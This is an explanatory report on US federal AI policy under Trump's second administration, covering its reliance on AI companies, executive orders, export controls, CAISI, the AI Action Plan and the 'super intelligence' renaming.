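# US federal AI policy under the second Trump administration: reliance on technology companies and the pursuit of superintelligence

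## Who makes federal AI policy, and what does deference mean?

Federal AI policy consists of the presidential orders, agency decisions, government contracts and statutes that shape how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence. Since Donald Trump began his second term on 20 January 2025, most of it has come from the White House and a few departments, while Congress has remained divided. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) summed up the president's doctrine as "build faster, regulate less, beat China". The administration has removed or opposed most binding rules on the most capable AI systems and left most safety decisions to the companies that make them. During 2026 it added some voluntary arrangements: reviews of new models before release; the White House Accord, a one-page pledge that the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September; and the Super Intelligence Force,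 a task force that Trump announced on 4 October.

How far this amounts to reliance on the companies depends on the government's legal powers and how it chooses to use them. Trump's officials disagree about how to use them.

### The technology and its makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a question about chemistry, which makes it hard to regulate by use, the way governments regulate drugs or cars. Basu counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the country's leading AI laboratories; Meta also builds large models. Many frontier models now work as AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or using websites to complete tasks with little supervision. An agent asked to repair a faulty program, for example, might open the files, run the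 tests and rewrite the code.

According to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 excelled at finding security holes in older software, which led White House officials who had at first avoided regulating AI to see it as a national security matter.

Superintelligence, in the technical sense, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A spam filter, for example, is AI but not superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright. By contrast, an executive order has directed federal agencies since 29 September 2026 to use "super intelligence", written as two words, for all artificial intelligence.

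### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a written presidential instruction, usually to federal agencies. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue one, but *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress, describes that power as an accepted part of the office. An order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Courts often judge whether it does by a test from *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Under that test, presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

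For AI, this means a president can tell the Commerce Department to test models but cannot make a company hand one over unless a statute supports the demand. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 makes no such demand. It gave the government's personnel office until 1 August to work on hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists and told the Justice Department to prioritise cybercrime that uses AI. It also created a category of "covered frontier models" for government review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that this review is voluntary for companies and involves no licence or mandatory clearance.

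The government can also make policy through procurement. It is a large customer and can set conditions on what it buys, within the law and the budget Congress provides. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration's AI website, lists eleven executive orders from January 2025 to June 2026. One of them, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerns the models that agencies use. A company that dislikes such terms can turn down the contract and still sell to other customers.

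Export controls reach further. Congress delegated this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security exercises it. The bureau can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export a particular item. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one addressed to Anthropic. It covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic responded by cutting off both models for all users, including Americans. Lutnick later withdrew the controls in a statement that appears in Fox Business' *Trump administration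 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users only receive answers to their questions, and never see the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau's own 2016 rule did not treat potential access to a technology as a release. Commerce might answer that a rival can copy some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on a huge number of Fable's replies, a practice called distillation. A legal technology firm sued over the letter on 23 June, but Anthropic had already complied, before any court had ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

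Other measures require Congress to act. Without a statute, a president cannot create a general licensing system for AI models, set new criminal penalties, write a federal rule on who pays for harm, or give a new regulator its own budget. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, also requires a statute or a regulation based on one. The Super Intelligence Force, for example, has no statutory authority and no budget, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

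Congress can also question how the executive uses its existing powers. Six days after the Anthropic letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) raised with Lutnick the concern that a step against one model raised questions for the whole American industry. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Such questions can embarrass an administration, but Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact a law the president has vetoed.

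### The order that Trump revoked

Joe Biden had used these powers differently. On 30 October 2023, three months after leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, he signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order assigned work to agencies, but Section 4.2 imposed reporting requirements on companies. Under an interim threshold, any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests.

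That duty bound private firms, so it needed a basis in statute. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. A critical analysis from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, highlighted this legal basis. The AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, also worked under the order. It drafted guidance on preventing misuse and, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order*, signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

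Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, along with dozens of others, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the reporting duty without a vote in Congress. A successor could undo Trump's own AI orders just as easily.

### The officials and their positions

The people in charge have changed quickly. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI "czar" until March 2026, when he reached the 130-day limit for temporary government employees (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence passing to a wider group that included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The main posts in October 2026 were as follows.

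| Official | Post | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Receives the Super Intelligence Force's work, with Trump |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Belongs to the force; presses the security concerns of banks |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Oversees export controls and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models |
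| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the force |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Helps lead the force; is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon chief technology officer | Helps lead the force |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Helps lead the force; consults industry |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science and technology office | Advises Trump; has no regulatory powers |
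| David Sacks | Co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's science and technology council | Advises Trump from outside; belongs to the force |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Belongs to the force |

Accounts of the task force's leadership differ. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts Clayton in charge, with Ferguson, Michael and Kupor as members. Stan says all four lead it. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names Clayton and Ferguson as its heads and adds Vance, Bessent, Sacks and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as members. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

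Wiles and Bessent have encouraged some oversight. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks and critical infrastructure, and E&E News' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* describes his impatience with the pace of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. On 21 May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on early government access to new models a few hours before the ceremony. Sacks had reportedly told him the order was too onerous. Wiles then took charge of a group that wanted to revive it, and Trump signed an order on 2 June.

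Wiles and Bessent wanted modest oversight. TechCentral.ie described their aim that spring as a framework in which companies would volunteer a first look at new models. Wiles had also said publicly that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. There is no record of either of them asking to require a licence for every frontier model.

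Sacks opposes a new regulator because, he argues, a "thicket of laws" already applies to AI (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). When the heads of several AI laboratories called in September for a slower pace, Sacks replied that they could slow down on their own, without using Washington to force competitors to do the same. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address what a company should do if it believes that its rivals would then take the lead.

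Michael's position is harder to classify. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) grouped Michael with Sacks in October, as wary of slowdowns and of rules that could reduce competition among frontier companies. Yet in the spring TechCentral.ie listed Michael and Hegseth among the "AI hawks" who wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos because they feared China would get them, and WIRED's sources said Michael mainly wanted early Pentagon access. These positions are consistent if Michael cares about who obtains a model and much less about how its developer tests it to protect the public.

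Other officials have said less, or their roles matter more than their opinions. Kupor argues against assuming "a static set of knowledge" and writing rules that soon go out of date, and suggested in October that the force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. Kratsios praises "flexible policy frameworks", but Commerce holds most of the legal powers. Vance warned an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Trump, who ranks above them all, said in September 2026 that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this remark with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. During the spring dispute, one official told WIRED that settling the infighting "only matters if it gets Trump to yes".

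### Four questions about deference

Deference here means leaving to companies a decision that the government could make itself, even if it would first have to ask Congress for the power. An administration that has no authority to license models and opposes any bill that would grant it is deferring, just as it would be if it had the authority and didn't use it. Four questions make this definition specific enough to test.

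- Who sets the safety standard? It may be the company, an industry body or a public agency.
- Who checks whether a model meets it? A company can test its own model, hire an auditor or submit to a government laboratory.
- Who can stop a release? Advice does not count here, only the legal power to forbid.
- Who pays for harm? The cost can fall on the developer, an insurer, the taxpayer or the person harmed.

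In aviation, a public regulator answers the first three questions. The Federal Aviation Administration writes the safety standards for aircraft, certifies each new design, and can ground a type already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Courts and insurers mostly settle the fourth question. Even in aviation, the government defers to companies to some extent. The agency had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened oversight of that practice in 2020.

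Under Biden, as under Trump, companies decided whether to release their AI models. Biden's order gave no official the power to block a release. It asked a federal agency to write testing guidelines, which companies were free to ignore. Developers ran their own tests, though the largest had to report the results to the government. The order did not settle who would pay if a model caused harm. When Trump revoked it, the government lost its right to the test results.

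## What did the administration change in 2025?

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office and spent much of 2025 dealing with the policies agencies had based on it. The main steps were an order in January, a speech by Vance in February, the renaming of the government's AI testing institute in June and a national plan in July. None of these imposed a new safety duty on companies that build frontier models, and only a few of the Biden-era measures the administration removed had bound private companies.

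### The January order

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which commits the United States to "global AI dominance". Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security had 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that obstructed the new goal. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime.

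All of this was addressed to the government, and Georgetown University's database of AI laws, in AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), classes the order as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. Companies had already lost their one reporting duty three days earlier. Trump later conflated the two steps. He wrote that he had revoked Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry" under the 23 January order, in the preamble to his December 2025 order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The notes to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* attribute the revocation to the order of 20 January.

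The January order's clearest effect was on the government's own use of AI. It gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The office issued replacements in April. Software Improvement Group, a software-testing company, says the new guidance drops some safeguards and purchasing restrictions, speeds up procurement and favours American-made AI. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who receives a benefit, before relying on them.

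### Vance's case against regulation

Vance made the same argument at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that its growth should favour workers.

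He objected to regulation partly because of its cost. Under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, small firms face endless compliance bills or the risk of huge fines, he said, and some have blocked European users instead. He also argued that the people who demand the strictest rules are often those who already lead the market, so governments should ask who benefits when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation. He added that power stations and chip factories, not "hand-wringing about safety", would decide who won in AI.

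The point about cost suits a law like the GDPR, which covers firms of every size, but it fits poorly with the rule Trump had just removed. Biden's reporting requirement covered only training runs that no graduate student and very few start-ups could afford, so it fell on the incumbents Vance distrusted. His question about who benefits is as useful when a large company asks for no rules at all as it is for any licensing proposal.

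Vance's speech was not binding, but it matched what the United States did at the summit, where it did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed (Associated Press, 2025). Vance did leave the government one large role, promising that it would protect American AI and chips from theft and stop hostile states from using AI against other countries' security. The July plan built on that exception.

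### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), survived Trump's revocation of Biden's order, but for a few weeks it looked as if staff cuts might close it. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February 2025 after a year in the post, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a job, expected to lose their positions, and called the institute "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* reported more cautiously that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". Fortune (2025) put the planned firings at up to 500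 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees and prematurely judged the institute "effectively done for".

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to restrict developers, and it tested models only with their agreement.

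Much of CAISI's mandate continues that work. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards and tests models for abilities that could threaten national security. Its role as industry's main contact in government is not new either, because Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had given the institute that role for voluntary testing. The changes are mostly in emphasis:

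- CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. Biden's memorandum had also asked for tests of whether a model could carry out malicious actions on its own or automate the building of other dangerous models. Lutnick's list doesn't mention either, though its wording leaves room for them.
- It assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and tracks how widely other countries' AI is spreading.
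- It represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, an odd job for a testing laboratory.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the centre as having the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The centre's day-to-day testing supports MacKenzie's view, but its stated priorities look more like Carvao's description. NIST slides from March 2026 list five focus areas for CAISI, beginning with the spread of AI through the American economy. The area closest to the old institute's purpose is "secure deployment".

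Kratsios told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. Chris Fall became director in April and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Any such instruction did not end publication altogether, since NIST's list of updates includes a Chinese model released in mid-August. The centre has since changed its name again, to fit the official term "super intelligence". Its mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats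 the June 2025 wording almost exactly, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The AI Action Plan

The plan that the January order had called for came out on 23 July 2025. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, wrote the 23-page document, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. An agency can ignore a recommendation without breaking the law, although its head may have to explain the decision to the president.

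The plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers cutting rules, spreading AI through government and industry, retraining workers, and encouraging open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The second, infrastructure, calls for exempting many data centres from lengthy environmental reviews, offering federal land for them, and strengthening the electricity grid and chip manufacturing. The third, diplomacy and security, calls for selling complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies while tightening controls on chips that might reach rivals. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed orders on data centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. The Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science, followed in November.

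The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) set out a broad review of existing rules. The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations held AI back. The budget office would then work with every agency to revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily" hindered it. The plan also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations begun under Biden, and of all its final orders, to find any that placed an undue burden on AI. The commission acted on this in December 2025, when it set aside a 2024 order barring Rytr, a small company with an AI writing tool, from selling a service that generated customer reviews. Still, the plan left existing law in place and suggested that regulators explore using model evaluations when they apply it to AI.

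The plan was much less hands-off on national security. It warned that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasoned that because American models lead the world, the dangers found in them are a preview of what adversaries will have later. The plan therefore told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks with other agencies, and the government to recruit leading AI researchers for the work. It also acknowledged that technologists often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling such systems.

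The plan called for compulsion in one area, the purchase of synthetic DNA. Federally funded research institutions would have to buy it from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation". The plan was less strict with frontier AI developers. CAISI, a public laboratory, would evaluate their models "in partnership" with them, but no official would gain the power to stop a release. The plan described the choice between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed as "fundamentally up to the developer".

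This mixture became harder to maintain as models improved. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's attention to national security was prescient, but that the White House had departed from the plan when it responded to actual vulnerabilities, which left markets uncertain.

### How much of the plan the government has carried out

An independent count exists. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) divided the plan into 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence on each, up to 27 August 2026. (The White House counts more than 90 actions, the figure that GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* uses; presumably it splits the list differently.)

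| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

In these figures, "completed" means that an agency issued what the plan asked for, which may be only a document or a programme. "Not publicly verifiable" may include secret work, especially on security. Even so, it is fairly clear that agencies have moved fastest where they could finish a task by publishing something.

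The science office began its review of existing rules with a request for information in September 2025, which is only a first step. The Energy Department identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres and chose four for a first round, but the Wilson Center found no completed data centre or delivered electricity that it could attribute to the plan. The export programme had received 78 applications, but Commerce had not yet publicly named a priority package. Model evaluation went better, with several published assessments of Chinese models, though the public record doesn't show whether agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

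The DNA screening proposal, the plan's most openly regulatory idea, has done worse, with no visible rule after a year. A 2024 framework still applies to federally funded research, and it relies on suppliers attesting that they follow the rules. The audit found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement the plan had asked for, and no system through which suppliers could warn one another about suspicious customers.

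### Rules repealed and rules that never existed

Trump's officials often speak as if they had freed AI companies from heavy regulation. The main Biden-era measures that they actually removed or replaced were these:

| Measure | Whom it bound | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order | Developers of the largest models | Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 |
| Budget office memos on using and buying AI | Federal agencies | The office replaced them in April 2025 |
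| Country-by-country limits on exports of AI chips | Chip exporters | Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce them |
| Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure | Mainly federal agencies | Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 in his own order on data centre permits |
| Trade commission order against Rytr | One company | The commission set it aside in December 2025 |
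| National security memorandum of October 2024 | Mainly defence and intelligence agencies | Trump replaced it in June 2026 |

The reporting duty was the only measure that dealt with the safety of privately owned frontier models, and it required companies only to provide information. No federal rule had required a licence to train a model or a government test before release. The action plan says Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which implies that no such regime was yet in place.

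There is a reasonable case for stopping such a regime before it starts. Reports on training runs and safety tests would have shown officials which models to regulate, and agencies seldom give up powers once they have them. If that is the reason for repeal, its main benefit to frontier developers was protection from future rules, not release from federal controls that were already holding back their models.

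Biden's national security memorandum also lasted longer than the administration's rhetoric suggested, staying in force for more than 16 months of Trump's term. When Trump replaced it, the White House's *Fact Sheet* criticized "ideological mandates" and dependence on a single supplier. The new memorandum told agencies to quickly adopt advanced models from several companies and to ensure that no company could, without approval, disable or alter a system the armed forces relied on.

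## What does the government mean by "super intelligence"?

In federal documents, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence of any kind. Trump made it the official name in Executive Order 14434, which he signed on 29 September 2026, the same day as the White House Accord. The order changed the term the executive branch uses but gave agencies no new powers and companies no new duties. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the government is pursuing superintelligence in the technical sense. What the government funds, permits and buys is better evidence.

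### The order of 29 September

Trump tried out the name "super intelligence" in public before issuing the order. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would use it, and he vowed to encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The winner received 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order mentions no other consultation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

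The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires every executive department and agency to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law allows. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical records. The Energy Department told its staff on 14 October that they did not have to update old web pages either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026). Statutes keep the old term because only Congress can amend them.

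The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" for Congress to consider. According to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026), part of his task is to say whether Congress should replace, widen or otherwise amend the current definition of AI in the US Code. By early December, Kratsios had apparently not published a proposal.

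Changing the statutory definition could matter more than the renaming, because other rules rely on that definition. Trump's January 2025 order on AI dominance, published in the Federal Register, is one example. If Congress narrowed the definition to the most capable systems, these rules could stop applying to ordinary software. A change of name alone would not affect what they cover.

Few people outside the executive branch have to follow the order. A day after it was signed, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would not adopt "SI" except for a model close to the technical threshold. On 27 October Trump promised to remove the old phrase from relevant documents "and everything else", and urged the *Wall Street Journal* to switch. He did not say when or how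 he would enforce the change, and the First Amendment would stop him from forcing a newspaper to adopt it.

Federal agencies have mostly complied, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both "super intelligence" and "AI" on government websites. The State Department describes Pax Silica, a programme to secure the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down the same page. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy".

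### One name, two meanings

The order defines "super intelligence" by pointing to section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, where Congress had already defined artificial intelligence. That definition sets no minimum level of ability and covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people have set.

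A spam filter meets this definition. People set its objective, which is to keep junk out of an inbox. It predicts whether each message is junk, then decides whether to move it, which changes a virtual environment. The filter is therefore "super intelligence" in the official sense, but it is nowhere near superintelligence in the technical sense, because sorting mail is the only intellectual work it can do. A chess program also meets the official definition. Although it beats every human player, it fails the technical test because it can only play chess.

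The renaming does not make superintelligence a national goal, because the official term means exactly what "AI" meant before. A federal promise to lead the world in "super intelligence" means the same as the earlier promise to lead the world in AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term this way. The projects it announced include one that uses AI agents to reason about underground rock and another on chemical separations, neither of which aims to surpass human thinkers in general.

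The White House justifies the new name by arguing in the order that today's frontier systems far exceed what people envisioned in 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a research workshop. That is true of frontier systems, but the order applies the new name to everything the old one covered, including software that the argument doesn't fit.

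The bigger practical problem is that the president's choice was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*. In writing, only a space and sometimes capitals distinguish the two terms, and they sound the same in speech. The day after Trump's UN speech, Roll Call published *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under the official vocabulary, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover all AI, including spam filters, which is not what Sanders and Casar want. A federal office studying superintelligence in the technical sense would now have to explain each time that it did not mean AI in general.

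### Is the government pursuing superintelligence?

Technology companies are building the AI systems. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon. Wang uses the term in its technical sense. According to Giella, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

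The government's declared aim, set out in the January 2025 order, is "global AI dominance", which is a position relative to rivals rather than a level of ability. A country could dominate with fairly modest systems if everyone else's were worse. But if leading companies at home and abroad are trying to build superintelligence, staying ahead means building it first, or at least being close when someone does. The policy has no stopping point short of that. The practical effect of this aim depends on government help, which so far consists mainly of research money, land and permits, and military contracts.

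#### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). The Energy Department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, experimental facilities and datasets in one platform, which researchers can then use to train specialised scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. According to CIO Dive, Kratsios oversees the programme and coordinates other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

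The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges for the programme to work on, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). There is no agreed way to measure research productivity, so it may be hard to tell whether the programme has met its main target.

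Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* noted at the time that the launch order named no budget. The scale of the funding was reported later, in July, in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). In October the Energy Department chose 18 more projects, bringing the first year's total to 297. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that the larger, second-phase awards in that round totaled $159 million, and that another $96 million went to early-career researchers. If the $159 million went to the 12 second-phase projects in the round, each received about $13 million on average.

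Some of this may not be additional support for science. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Rigzone's *Trump Issues EO to Launch DOE Led Genesis Mission* quotes Trump comparing the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The comparison is misleading about who is in control. In the 1940s the government owned the bomb and the main plants that made its fuel, and it decided when to use the weapon. The Genesis Mission gives scientists better tools, but participating companies still own their frontier models. It is a large public programme for using AI, and its published goals do not include building a general system that surpasses human experts.

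#### Land and permits for data centres

Federal help with data centres affects frontier models more directly, because developers need enormous computing power to train and run them. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318 (reproduced by Counsel Stack in its notes to the US Code), which speeds up federal permits for large AI data centres and the power lines, gas turbines and other equipment that serve them. A project can qualify if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, or if it would add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, roughly what 80,000 American homes use.

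The order works in several ways:

- It tells agencies to find more kinds of construction that they can exempt from detailed environmental review.
- It lets them presume that a project does not need such a review merely because federal money covers less than half its cost.
- It directs the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.
- It opens suitable federal land, including some military sites, to developers.

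The Energy Department picked its first four sites in the same month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All have long histories of nuclear work. Private developers are expected to pay for the buildings.

So far this help has mostly meant faster paperwork and offers of land, and in its August audit the Wilson Center could not attribute any finished data centre to it. Companies were already building on private land. Many communities oppose new data centres, and a federal permit does not settle local zoning disputes. Still, the policy removes obstacles for the companies with the largest computing needs, and none of the permitting order's conditions concern the safety of the models trained in the data centres.

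#### Military use

In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies on military use of their AI. In June Trump issued a national security memorandum that called for several suppliers and limited what a company could do to a system the military relied on.

These rules reduce the military's reliance on any single company but not on the industry, because every supplier is still a private developer and the government has no frontier model of its own. If anything, faster adoption increases that reliance. It also gives developers an incentive to keep improving their systems, because the military wants the most capable ones available. That incentive is not specific to superintelligence, since a commander who wants quicker intelligence analysis doesn't need a system that outperforms people at everything.

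The evidence suggests that the government is helping companies that pursue superintelligence, but is not running a public project to build it. Such a project would probably involve a federal programme with a target for general ability, public money for training frontier models, and some government ownership of the result. None of the public measures described here has those features. The distinction matters for responsibility, because the government has helped to speed up the work while leaving companies to decide how far to go. It may matter little to someone worried about the outcome, since the same system might be built either way.

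### What Trump has said since September

Trump's public remarks on the danger of AI have shifted since September, though not steadily in one direction.

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. At the signing on 29 September, he promised never to "stifle" the technology. This was already the administration's position. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the June order that set up voluntary reviews of new models, opens by crediting American success partly to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On the day of the signing, Vance also praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

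By early November Trump sounded more open to limits on AI. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but in the same remarks he said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported. On 4 December he again defended the new name and added that the technology "might be too super" at times, so "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

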